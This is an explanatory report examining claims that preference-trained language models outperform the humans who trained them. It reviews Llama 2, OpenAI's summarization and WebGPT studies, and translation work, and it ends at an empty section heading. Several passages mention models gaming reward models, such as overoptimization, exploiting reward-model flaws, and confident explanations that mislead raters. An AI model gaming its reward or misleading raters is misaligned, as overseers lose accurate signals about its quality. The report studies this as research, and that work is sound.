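# Can training on human preferences produce better work than any of the people who supplied them?

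## What is claimed, and how preference training works

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing writing. The companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT then train the model further on data supplied by people. Some write example answers for the model to imitate (demonstrations). Others read two answers to the same request and pick the better one (a comparison). In this report, "contributors" are the people who supplied either kind of data.

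Preference training is the part of training that relies on comparisons. Since 2020, when researchers applied it to summaries of online posts, several groups have reported that judges prefer the resulting models' work to human work. This is slightly odd because both the original text and the judgments of quality came from people, so it is not obvious where any extra quality would come from.

The best-known statement of the claim is in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on its family of openly released models. Touvron and colleagues note that even proficient annotators vary a lot in how they write. A model that imitates them learns from the bad examples as well as the good, and it cannot write better than the best of them. People are arguably more consistent when they choose between two answers. They can also judge writing that they could not have produced, much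 as someone who cannot paint can still appreciate a painting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, should therefore not have the same limit. Touvron and colleagues "posit" that RLHF fundamentally drives the superior writing of language models in tasks where the models surpass human annotators, and they cite two studies as documentation. Slides from a tutorial the same year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, quote from the passage.

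"Posit" is a fair word for the claim. The paper's own support is a plot in which the worst answers drop out from one version of the model to the next, and the training is designed to raise the kind of scores plotted. Meta also ran a large human evaluation, with about 4,000 prompts and three raters for each, but it compared the chat model with other chat models and included no human-written answers. The claim therefore depends heavily on the two citations.

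### The two studies it cites

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) with human workers at labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included judging whether a tweet is about content moderation, and whether its writer wants to keep or repeal a particular US internet law. The workers, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, got the same instructions as ChatGPT. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average and cost about a thirtieth as much.

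Accuracy in that study means agreement with trained annotators, who were three political science students. Their labels served as the correct answers, so ChatGPT could not have been more accurate than they were. The accuracy figures cover only texts on which both annotators agreed. ChatGPT was, however, more consistent. Two students gave the same label 79% of the time, two crowd workers 56%, and two runs of ChatGPT 91% or 97%, depending on the randomness setting. But agreement between two runs of one program is not much like agreement between two people, and a program that gave every tweet the same label would score 100%.

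None of this is about writing, and it shows very little about RLHF, because Gilardi and colleagues tested one finished product and no version of it from before the preference step. A follow-up from the same group, *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to the needed test by extending the comparison with crowd workers to openly available models. These included FLAN-T5, which Google fine-tuned on worked tasks without any preference step, and a LLaMA model whose label ("sft") marks it as trained by imitation. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), the open models also beat the crowd workers and came close to ChatGPT. If that second-hand summary is right, beating crowd workers at labelling does not require RLHF. Alizadeh and colleagues also report that after further training on labelled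 examples, which is also imitation, open models could match or pass off-the-shelf GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The win over human labellers is also less general than the title of the original study suggests. In *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance on Complex Social Media*, Green, Shea and colleagues (2025) asked three versions of ChatGPT to sort 560 comments by the tactic each used to object to someone else's post. They scored the models against existing human annotations using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. With its best prompt, GPT-4 reached 0.83 on physical threats but only 0.48 on accusations of moral corruption. With one prompt, the newer GPT-4o identified no instances of either. The models had trouble with cultural euphemisms and with identifying the target of an attack. Whether a model "outperforms humans" at labelling depends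 a lot on which humans supply the answer key. In this study it came from Mechanical Turk workers, each trained on one tactic, whereas in the original study such workers were the ones being scored.

The second citation does involve some writing. Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, gave ChatGPT 795 tweets from a dataset of implicit hate speech and asked whether each was hateful and why. It said yes to 636, or 80%. The dataset's annotators had labelled all 795 as hateful, so the figure shows only how often ChatGPT agreed when they had said yes, and a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

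Crowd workers then rated explanations for 100 of the tweets on two seven-point scales. ChatGPT's explanations scored higher on clarity, 5.39 against 4.68 for the human-written ones, but there was no statistically significant difference in informativeness. The human-written explanations were a weak comparison. They were only short statements of what a tweet implied, which the dataset's annotators had written for an earlier project. In the example that Huang and colleagues give, the human text is four words long, while ChatGPT's answers give a full sentence or two of reasons, so it is not surprising that readers found ChatGPT's clearer.

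The same study also had a more troubling result. On the tweets that ChatGPT had not classified as hateful, crowd workers who saw only the tweet also leaned towards "not hateful", with an average rating of −0.41 on a scale from −1 to +1. ChatGPT's explanation moved the average to −0.52, while the human-written one moved it to +0.29. Huang and colleagues warn that ChatGPT's explanations could mislead people when it is wrong.

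They mention RLHF once, as background on how OpenAI built ChatGPT. So neither cited source isolates the effect of the preference step or compares a model with the people who trained it. The claim may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

### From base model to preference-trained model

Preference training starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Meta trained its Llama 2 base models on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions in the same style, because both patterns occur in its training text.

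The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate demonstrations written by contributors. Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and found that a modest number of careful examples worked better than millions of mediocre ones.

The ceiling argument applies to this stage. A model that imitated its demonstrators perfectly would produce the same spread of answers as they do. A judge comparing a random answer from the model with a random answer from the demonstrators would then pick the model's half the time, and less than half the time if the other answer came from the best demonstrator. A higher rate would have to come from something other than perfect imitation, but not necessarily from preference training, because real models imitate imperfectly and carry over a great deal from the base text that no demonstrator wrote.

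When Meta's researchers checked 180 examples by hand for the Llama 2 paper, they were surprised to find that the supervised model's outputs, before any RLHF, were "often competitive with" what the annotators had written. For this reason, they moved annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons. The check was small, the researchers did it themselves, and they give no win rate (the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one source of outputs to another). Still, the finding counts against the view that RLHF brought the model up to the level of its human writers, since at most it could have raised the model from that level to above it.

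The third step is to collect comparisons. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, and picked one using Meta's criteria. They also marked how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, each with new answers from the latest model. The annotators never compared an answer with their own writing, so the data contains no direct information about whether the model writes better than they do.

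"Better" at this step means better by someone's standard, and it can be unclear whose. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers' judgment, annotators who supply independent evidence about some fact, and annotators who have a say because they represent the public. A model that wins by the designers' standard has satisfied the company's guidelines, which is quite different from being better in general.

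No one can ask a person to judge every output during training, so developers train a substitute. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. For each comparison, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, used here as the predicted probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a 2 and the rejected one a 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss rises to about 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A high score means that people would probably choose the answer over the alternatives, but the answer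 may still be wrong, or no better than what a person would have written.

Meta added a margin to the formula, so that a "significantly better" answer had to outscore the other by more. Even so, the reward model is a rough substitute for the annotators. On held-out comparisons about helpfulness, Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the annotator 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was about 81% when the annotator had called one answer significantly better, and about 55% when the difference was negligible.

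The last step uses the reward model to change the language model, and there are several ways to do it. In RLHF proper, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a KL penalty from the score:

reward = r(answer) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Meta set β to 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones. Without this penalty, the model can drift to answers that score well but read badly because they exploit flaws in the reward model. Overoptimization means training past the point where a higher score means lower quality as people judge it. Willison (2024) quotes the AI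 researcher Andrej Karpathy, who describes the reward as a proxy for what looks good to humans and says that developers cannot run RLHF for long before the model games it. Touvron and colleagues had not yet seen their reward scores diverge from human preferences, and guessed that updating the model in repeated rounds may have helped to prevent this.

Best-of-n is a simpler method. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. On its own, this does not change the language model. Meta also fine-tuned its model to imitate the winning answers. It used only this method until the fourth round of its RLHF work, then added a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

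That detail complicates the contrast between imitation and RLHF. In Meta's earlier rounds, the update itself was imitation, but the model now imitated its own best attempts, as ranked by the reward model. At this stage, Meta trained its smaller models on the largest model's samples rather than their own. The ceiling that Touvron and colleagues describe applies to imitating annotators, not to imitating a selected set of better answers. The method also made the third version worse at rhyming poems than earlier ones, until Meta put the best samples from previous rounds back into the training data.

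Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from the comparisons directly and, as Coyne notes, omits both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The trick is mathematical. The penalized reward above has a known best solution, in which the trained model gives each answer a probability p proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β), where p₀ is the starting model's probability for that answer. Solving for r gives β × log(p/p₀), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Putting this into the reward model's loss makes the shared term cancel, which leaves

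loss = −log σ( β log[p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

Every quantity here is a probability that the language model itself can compute. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model, and β again controls how far the model moves.

### Better than which humans

"Better than humans" can mean at least four things in this literature, and papers are not always careful about which one they have shown.

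The weakest claim is that judges prefer the model's output to the reference texts in a dataset. People wrote those texts, but often for another purpose, in a hurry, or without the instructions that the model received. The explanations in Huang and colleagues' study are reference texts of this kind. A stronger claim is that the model beats the project's own demonstrators on average. They had the same task and were paid to do it properly. A still stronger claim is that the model beats the best contributor. Touvron and colleagues place their ceiling at this level, so a direct test of their claim has to show a model beating the most skilled of the people who trained it. The strongest claim is that the model beats the best human alive at the task, who probably never worked for an annotation company. The crowd workers in the Gilardi study do not fit any of these groups, since they were outsiders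 whom the researchers hired for the comparison.

An average can hide the difference between these levels. Suppose judges compare a model with three writers equally often, and prefer the model in 75% of comparisons with the first, 60% with the second and 35% with the third. Its pooled win rate is (75 + 60 + 35) / 3, or about 57%. A paper could truthfully report that judges preferred the model to human writers, even though they preferred the third writer to the model in 65% of comparisons.

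The pooled figure also depends on how much each person wrote. If the strongest writer supplied only a tenth of the human texts and the other two split the rest, the same model would have a win rate of about 64% against the same three writers. Good writers tend to be expensive and scarce, so I expect real datasets to underrepresent them, though a project that sends more work to its best people would do the opposite.

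Comparing the model with each writer separately takes more data than most studies collect. With 20 comparisons against the third writer, a result of 35% has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the model could still be her equal. With 200 comparisons, the margin shrinks to about 7 points.

How ties are counted also affects the reported win rate. Against ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of human comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Its win rate can correctly be reported as 36% with ties included, or as 53%, a majority, with ties dropped.

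### Three kinds of gain

If a preference-trained model does beat some group of people, we still need to compare it with the base model to see what changed inside it to make that possible.

Suppose a model summarizes contracts, and one contract has an unusual penalty clause that a good summary should mention. If the base model never catches the clause, even with many attempts and carefully worded prompts, and the trained model does, training has added a new ability. If the base model catches it in one attempt out of 20 and the trained model nearly always does, the gain is elicitation, meaning that training has made the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally or with the right prompt. If both models miss the clause equally often, but the trained one writes a tidier and more confident summary that judges prefer, the gain is in presentation.

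A win rate doesn't distinguish these three cases, because the judge's choice looks the same in each. Repeated attempts help distinguish the first two. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. For the base model that succeeds one time in 20, pass@1 is 5%, but pass@20 is about 64% if the attempts are independent. A trained model with a pass@1 of 64% would look much better on a single try, but training might have added no knowledge of contracts.

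Presentation needs a different check, which scores the content separately from how it reads. Huang and colleagues' ratings are a small example, with a clear gain in clarity and no detectable gain in informativeness. Clarity is part of what makes an explanation good, but it becomes a problem when judges take it as a sign of accuracy.

People close to the work describe the gain differently. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), the host Jon Krohn introduced RLHF as a shift from the average of human responses to "excellent, often superhuman quality". His guest Thomas Scialom, the last author of the Llama 2 paper, made a more modest claim. He said the capabilities emerge when the base model learns from text, "but then it's hard to access", and fine-tuning refines what is there. He was describing elicitation, which fits poorly with his own paper's suggestion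 that the model can write things that even the best annotators would not have attempted.

But the two accounts are compatible, because one compares the trained model with the base model and the other compares it with the annotators. The base model was trained on far more text than any annotator has read, and it may already occasionally produce answers better than any the annotators would write. Training that only made it produce such answers reliably would add no new ability, but could still make its work better than that of every person who contributed.

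## Summaries preferred to the human-written references

OpenAI produced the first clear case of a preference-trained model beating human writing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the models' summaries to the ones the posters had written.

Many Reddit users end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a line or two summarizing it. From a public collection of about 3 million such posts, the researchers kept 123,169. They chose forums that a general reader could follow, and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would vary less. About two-thirds of the posts are about relationships. The supervised models learned to imitate these TL;DRs, so the posters are the demonstrators in this experiment, although they were not writing for that purpose and had no instructions.

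The comparisons came from other people, about 80 contractors according to OpenAI's announcement. Labelers in an earlier study, from 2019, had relied on simple heuristics, so the researchers supervised these contractors closely, with paid training, a shared chat room and video calls, and fired the weakest. Before seeing a post, a labeler wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean, which exposes ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The labeler then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

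In one subset of comparisons, where the same small model wrote both summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Over the whole training set, two labelers agreed 72% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time. So a second trained reader would have picked the other summary in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

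The researchers then used the comparisons for RLHF. They kept a KL penalty because optimizing too strongly against an earlier reward model had made the summaries worse.

### Results on Reddit

Labelers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only imitated the posters won 43% of its comparisons. That fits the ceiling argument reasonably well, since a perfect imitator would win half. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

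Length accounted for some of this preference. The labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which of two summaries a labeler will pick, based on which sources wrote them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. For the larger model, the expected win rate at equal length was about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the preference-trained and supervised models of that size.

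The correction assumes that extra length adds the same value whoever wrote the summary, which may be wrong. But the larger model also beat the references when the researchers analyzed shorter and longer summaries separately, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Labelers also scored individual summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes) and overall quality. The preference-trained models beat the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model got a 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the supervised model of the same size.

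One of the paper's examples shows better coverage. A 20-year-old man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. His own summary doesn't mention that the date is tomorrow or that the two of them will cycle there. The preference-trained model's summary includes both facts and is only a few words longer. The gain in content is modest, since everything the model needed was in the post.

Producing the preferred summaries may not have required a new ability either. When the researchers used best-of-n with the supervised model, labelers judged the selected summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning at the same average reward. So the supervised model could already produce at least some of the better summaries.

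### Who was beaten

The posters knew their own stories better than anyone, but they weren't writing to meet the labelers' criteria. The researchers defined a good summary as one that conveys the post to somebody who can't read it. A TL;DR appears on the same page as the post, and its author may only want a laugh or a quick answer. The models also had an advantage over the posters, who had never heard of the judges. The judges came from the group that had supplied the comparisons, so the models had trained on tens of thousands of examples of what these judges wanted.

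The labelers could probably have written better summaries than the posters did. In a separate test, they made small edits to improve existing summaries, some by posters and some by supervised models, and other people preferred the edited version 84% of the time. But the study did not include summaries that labelers wrote from scratch, so it can't show whether the model writes better than they do. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the models have "likely not reached human-level performance", because the references are not the best that people can do.

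### Better data or better training

It is unclear how much even the win over the posters owes to the preference step. The supervised model learned from TL;DRs that strangers had written quickly, while the preference-trained model also had thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. A fair test would have been to pay the same labelers to spend the same time writing careful summaries, and then train a model to imitate those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and say that collecting those summaries was too expensive. The gap between 43% and 61% therefore reflects both a different kind of training and a much better source of human data.

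A small later study suggests that the data matter a lot. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) used the same Reddit dataset but collected written criticism instead of comparisons. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback across many tasks, first summarized 100 posts. The researchers commented on each summary, InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions in response, and a program picked the revision closest in meaning to the comments. The researchers then trained GPT-3 simply to imitate the chosen revisions.

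On 100 new posts, the resulting model won 51% of comparisons with the posters' summaries, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-3 trained on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries won 44%, InstructGPT won 35%, and GPT-3 without any of this training won 19%. The standard errors are 4 to 5 points, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But judges who compared the two trained models directly preferred the one trained on revisions to the one trained on unrevised summaries 57% of the time.

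This comparison doesn't replace the missing control, because GPT-3 was 26 times larger than the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and a model had written the improved examples, with people only commenting on them. Still, imitation was enough to match the posters once the examples were better. InstructGPT's 35% also shows that training on human feedback in general did not guarantee a win even over hurried Reddit posters, at least with these judges.

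### News articles and their references

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained models on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, using the bullet-point highlights that accompany each article as references. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model averaged 5.25, compared with 4.41 for its supervised counterpart and 5.54 for the references. The model's skill carried over quite well to news, but its summaries still scored below the references.

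According to OpenAI's announcement, the model beats the references once length is controlled. That seems to depend on whether the correction lengthens the model's summaries or shortens the references. The model's news summaries averaged 175 characters and the references 314. By the paper's estimate, 100 extra characters go with 0.87 more points for the model and 0.14 more for the references. If the model's summaries are lengthened to 314 characters, their predicted score is about 6.5, far above the references. If the references are shortened to 175 characters, their predicted score is about 5.35, still slightly above the model's. The second calculation looks safer because the standard deviation of the model's summary lengths was only 30 characters, so hardly any of them can have come near 314.

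The references were easy to beat. Labelers gave the first three sentences of the article, copied verbatim, an average score of 6.23. These were about 50% longer than the references, but after adjusting for length they still scored an estimated 5.68, against 5.54 for the references. The researchers suspected a labeling error and checked 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. News sites often write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, and the dataset omits headlines.

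In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness when crowd workers rated summaries of 100 articles from this dataset. Faithfulness in the table is the share of ratings in which a worker judged the summary true to the article. The other two scores run from 1 to 5.

| Source of summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
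|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| GPT-3, instruction only | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3, shown five references | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Pegasus, trained to imitate references | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| Instruct Davinci, instruction only | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |

Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, did best. But Pegasus, an older model trained on the references, also outscored them on all three measures, as did the base model GPT-3 when its prompt included five references as examples. Outscoring these references is therefore no evidence for preference training.

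It also shows that a model trained to imitate examples can do better than the average example. This is probably because many of the references' faults are haphazard, such as a missing point in one and a stray fact in another, and a model that learns the common pattern need not reproduce them.

Bad examples can still make a model's summaries less faithful. XSum, a second news dataset, uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference and removes it from the article, so the reference can state facts that the remaining text doesn't contain. The references scored only 0.37 for faithfulness. Instruct Davinci's summaries of these articles scored 0.97 when it was given only an instruction and 0.77 when it was also given five such references as examples.

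### Freelance writers

To get better human-written summaries for comparison, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers through the online marketplace Upwork and gave them a trial round first. The writers had experience with blog posts, landing pages and product descriptions, but were not specialists in summarizing. They were paid $4 to summarize each article in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter, which took an estimated 12 to 15 minutes. Instruct Davinci tends to exceed word limits, so the researchers asked it for 25 words and got about 50.

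Crowd workers rated the model's summaries and those by paid writers about equally. The writers scored 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, and the model scored 4.26 and 4.40. The original references, averaged over both datasets, scored 3.59 and 3.45. The model's clear advantage over these weak references disappeared when it was compared with paid writers.

Six annotators then compared 100 pairs without knowing who had written what, and overall chose the writers' and the model's summaries equally often. But they hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07. Some annotators consistently favoured the model and others the writers, perhaps because the styles were so different. Passages copied from the article averaged about 12 words in the model's summaries and about 2 in the writers'. With so little agreement,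 the even split reflects the six annotators' mix of tastes more than any shared standard of quality.

One annotator had also written some of the human summaries. The passages this person copied from an article averaged only 2.5 words. The model copied much longer passages, yet this annotator preferred its summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues see a possible gap between how people write and how they judge, which training on comparisons might take advantage of. But the margin of error on 100 pairs is about 10 points, so this annotator may have had no real preference. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of training on preferences. OpenAI had not disclosed exactly how it trained Instruct Davinci, and the researchers list better training examples and a wider range of tasks as other possible reasons for its success.

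### Human translations

Models sometimes outscore human references in translation too. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) compared the human-written sentences in FLORES-200, a standard translation dataset, with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, a smaller model built for translation. They used two automatic metrics that score a translation against the source text, without a reference, and closely track human ratings. For translation into English from five languages, ALMA outscored the human text 73% of the time on one metric and 60% on the other. For translation out of English, it did so 42% and 35% of the time.

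Much of this difference probably comes from how the dataset was built. Translators worked from English sentences, so the English "reference" is the original and the "source" given to the model is a translation of it. Xu and colleagues' example of a flawed reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which they fault for not spelling out CEP, Haiti's electoral council. The Chinese version does spell it out, but it wrongly says that Martelly, then Haiti's president, was chosen for the council for the fifth time. GPT-4's English translation repeats this mistake, and Xu and colleagues present that translation as better than the reference.

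Only the figures for translation out of English compare the models with human translators. The humans averaged higher on both metrics, although GPT-4 was close behind.

Xu and colleagues then used the metrics to build preference data. For each sentence they took the human text, GPT-4's version and ALMA's, and labelled the highest-scoring one preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected. They trained ALMA on these pairs with a variant of DPO that they call contrastive preference optimization (CPO):

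loss = −log σ( β log p(preferred) − β log p(rejected) ) − log p(preferred)

Unlike DPO, this method leaves out the starting model's probabilities, which saves memory and time. The last term rewards the model for imitating the preferred translation. The method is still in use, for instance in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026).

The researchers also trained ALMA simply to imitate the preferred translations, a comparison the Reddit study lacked. On separate test sentences translated out of English, ALMA started at 82.7 on one of the metrics, and the human references scored 83.5. ALMA scored 82.4 after imitation, 82.1 after ordinary DPO, and 85.7 after CPO. So training on the contrast between better and worse translations helped here, but only in combination with imitation.

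However, most of the preferences came from automatic metrics. People had labelled only about 1,000 of the pairs, and those labels made little difference to the result. The same metrics also graded the trained model, so a higher score could partly reflect their quirks. Xu and colleagues checked for this by selecting the data with one metric and testing with others, and the gains remained. That is reassuring, though different metrics can share the same flaws. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that automatic scores in an annual translation competition may favour systems that use such metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. The official ranking therefore relies on human evaluation.

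The human check on CPO was fairly small. Four bilingual speakers rated translations of 400 Chinese sentences by ALMA before and after CPO training, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. They rated the new version higher 37.5% of the time, the old one higher 22% of the time, and the two equally otherwise. They did not rate the human references, so only the metrics support the claim that the model surpasses them.

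More recent work has used expert judges, but has not always compared the models' output with human work. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), specialists in Ancient Greek graded the errors that three commercial models made in translating the physician Galen. The study recommends checking the models' technical vocabulary against the source, and leaves a blind comparison with human translations to later work.

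## Web research and assistant replies compared with paid writers

The Reddit posters whom OpenAI's summarization model outperformed were unpaid and had no instructions, but two later studies compared models with people who were paid and instructed. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI researchers trained a model to research questions on the web and compared its answers with those of the contractors who had demonstrated the task for it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic with freelance writers. The models did slightly better than the people in both studies.

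### One browser for people and model

OpenAI's GPT-3 could not look anything up, so Nakano and colleagues built a text-only web browser and trained GPT-3 to use it. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

At each step, the model receives a written summary that includes the question, part of the current web page and a record of its past actions. It replies with one command, such as searching Bing, clicking a link, finding a phrase on the page, scrolling or quoting a passage. The browser carries out the command, saves any quoted passage and returns a new summary, which is the model's only memory of what it has done. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it writes an answer from the saved passages and cites them.

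The human demonstrators used a graphical version of the same browser, with essentially the same information and commands. To stop anyone copying existing answers, the browser removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked pages that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

Fifty-six contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, supplied 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, and 21,548 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers, which took about 10 minutes each. Five of the contractors provided about half of the data. When comparing answers, contractors judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, without having to research the facts themselves. They then weighed this against how well the answer dealt with the question and how clearly it read. Two contractors agreed 73% of the time, about as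 often as in the summarization study.

The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, which it needed to learn the browser commands. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. In their best system, which used best-of-64, the imitation model researched and answered each question 64 separate times, and the judges saw the answer that the reward model scored highest. The comparisons therefore affected only the choice among the imitation model's answers.

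### The demonstrators and the Reddit answers

Judges preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the model's citations, because Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new judges and gave them only brief instructions.

Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% result against the demonstrators more meaningful than the comparison with Reddit answers, for several reasons. The model and the demonstrators both gave references, without which an answer's accuracy is hard to check even with a search engine. The longer instructions made it clearer what the judges were rewarding. The model and the demonstrators also wrote in similar styles, whereas judges might have been able to tell a Reddit answer from a model's. Finally, people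 go to ELI5 for an original, simple explanation rather than a summary of what is on the web, and many questions there get only a few low-effort replies.

One randomly chosen example in the paper shows how low the Reddit standard could be. Somebody asked why we decided that certain words are "bad". The top Reddit answer recommends a podcast and says almost nothing else. The model gives a short overview of the kinds of words that people find offensive and why. The demonstrator's answer is mostly about the history of two insults, and it repeats a claim from Dictionary.com that one racist comparison goes back "hundreds of centuries". That can hardly be right, but a judge following the instructions could have counted the claim as supported because it had a reference.

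Other studies also suggest that whether a model beats Reddit users depends on which of their answers researchers choose. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked experts in seven fields to compare highly upvoted Reddit answers with answers from a version of GPT-3 without a browser. The experts preferred GPT-3's answers 62% of the time. The figure was 90% in both law and economics but only 24% in history, where the questions and the human answers were longest.

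*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) used a harder baseline, keeping only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link and was neither very long nor very short. Its model, GopherCite, supports answers with quotations from web pages. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to these Reddit answers only 43% of the time, even when it used both reinforcement learning and best-of-64 selection. The questions and raters differed from WebGPT's, so the two win rates are not directly comparable.

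Preference training did improve GopherCite's answers a lot. On the same questions, raters found 36% of the imitation-only model's answers both plausible and supported by the quoted evidence, compared with 67% after reinforcement learning and best-of-16 selection. So a large gain from preference training doesn't guarantee that a model will outperform people.

### How much the comparisons added

Nakano and colleagues take the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, because they would not expect a model to pass 50% by imitating demonstrations alone. They concede that an imitating model might still pass 50% by being "less noisy", since it need not copy every mistake its demonstrators make.

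The researchers did not compare the imitation-only model with the demonstrators, but they compared it with the preference-trained versions. Judges preferred best-of-64 to plain imitation 68% of the time. A version trained with reinforcement learning, which gave one answer per question, beat plain imitation 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 added little benefit. They suspect that both methods exploit the same weaknesses in the reward model, and that reinforcement learning makes the model's attempts less varied, which leaves less to choose from.

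These figures allow a rough estimate of how plain imitation would have done against the demonstrators. A 56% win rate means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27, and a 68% win rate means odds of 2.13. The formula behind reward models assumes that such odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If so, the imitation model's odds against the demonstrators are 1.27 / 2.13, or about 0.60, a win rate of 37%. The same calculation gives about 45% for the reinforcement-learning model.

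Real preferences may not fit together this neatly. But if the estimates are roughly right, neither imitation alone nor reinforcement learning with a single attempt passed 50%. The system beat its demonstrators only when it could make 64 attempts and submit the best one. Nakano and colleagues note that this lets it visit many more websites and choose with hindsight. The demonstrators submitted one answer each, and they might well have won if the reward model had also picked the best of several human answers to each question.

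The summarization study left open whether putting the same labour into better demonstrations would have achieved as much. The WebGPT figures allow a guess at this too. The 16,000 training comparisons took about 2,700 hours, in which the contractors could have produced about 10,700 more demonstrations, bringing the total to 2.7 times the original number. The researchers found that each doubling of the demonstrations raised the model's reward score by about 0.13, on a scale where a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% win rate. If that trend continued, the extra demonstrations would have added about 0.19 points, and the improved imitation model would have beaten the original about 55% of the time.

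That is a little below the 58% for reinforcement learning and well below the 68% for best-of-64. So the comparisons seem to have been a better use of the contractors' time, although most of the advantage depends on generating 64 attempts at every question.

The result also depends on how well the researchers set up the imitation model. Much of the gap they first saw between imitation and reinforcement learning disappeared when they tuned how long the imitation model trained and how much randomness it used. Researchers who train an imitation model carelessly could easily credit preference training with gains that better tuning would have brought.

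### Preferred answers and true ones

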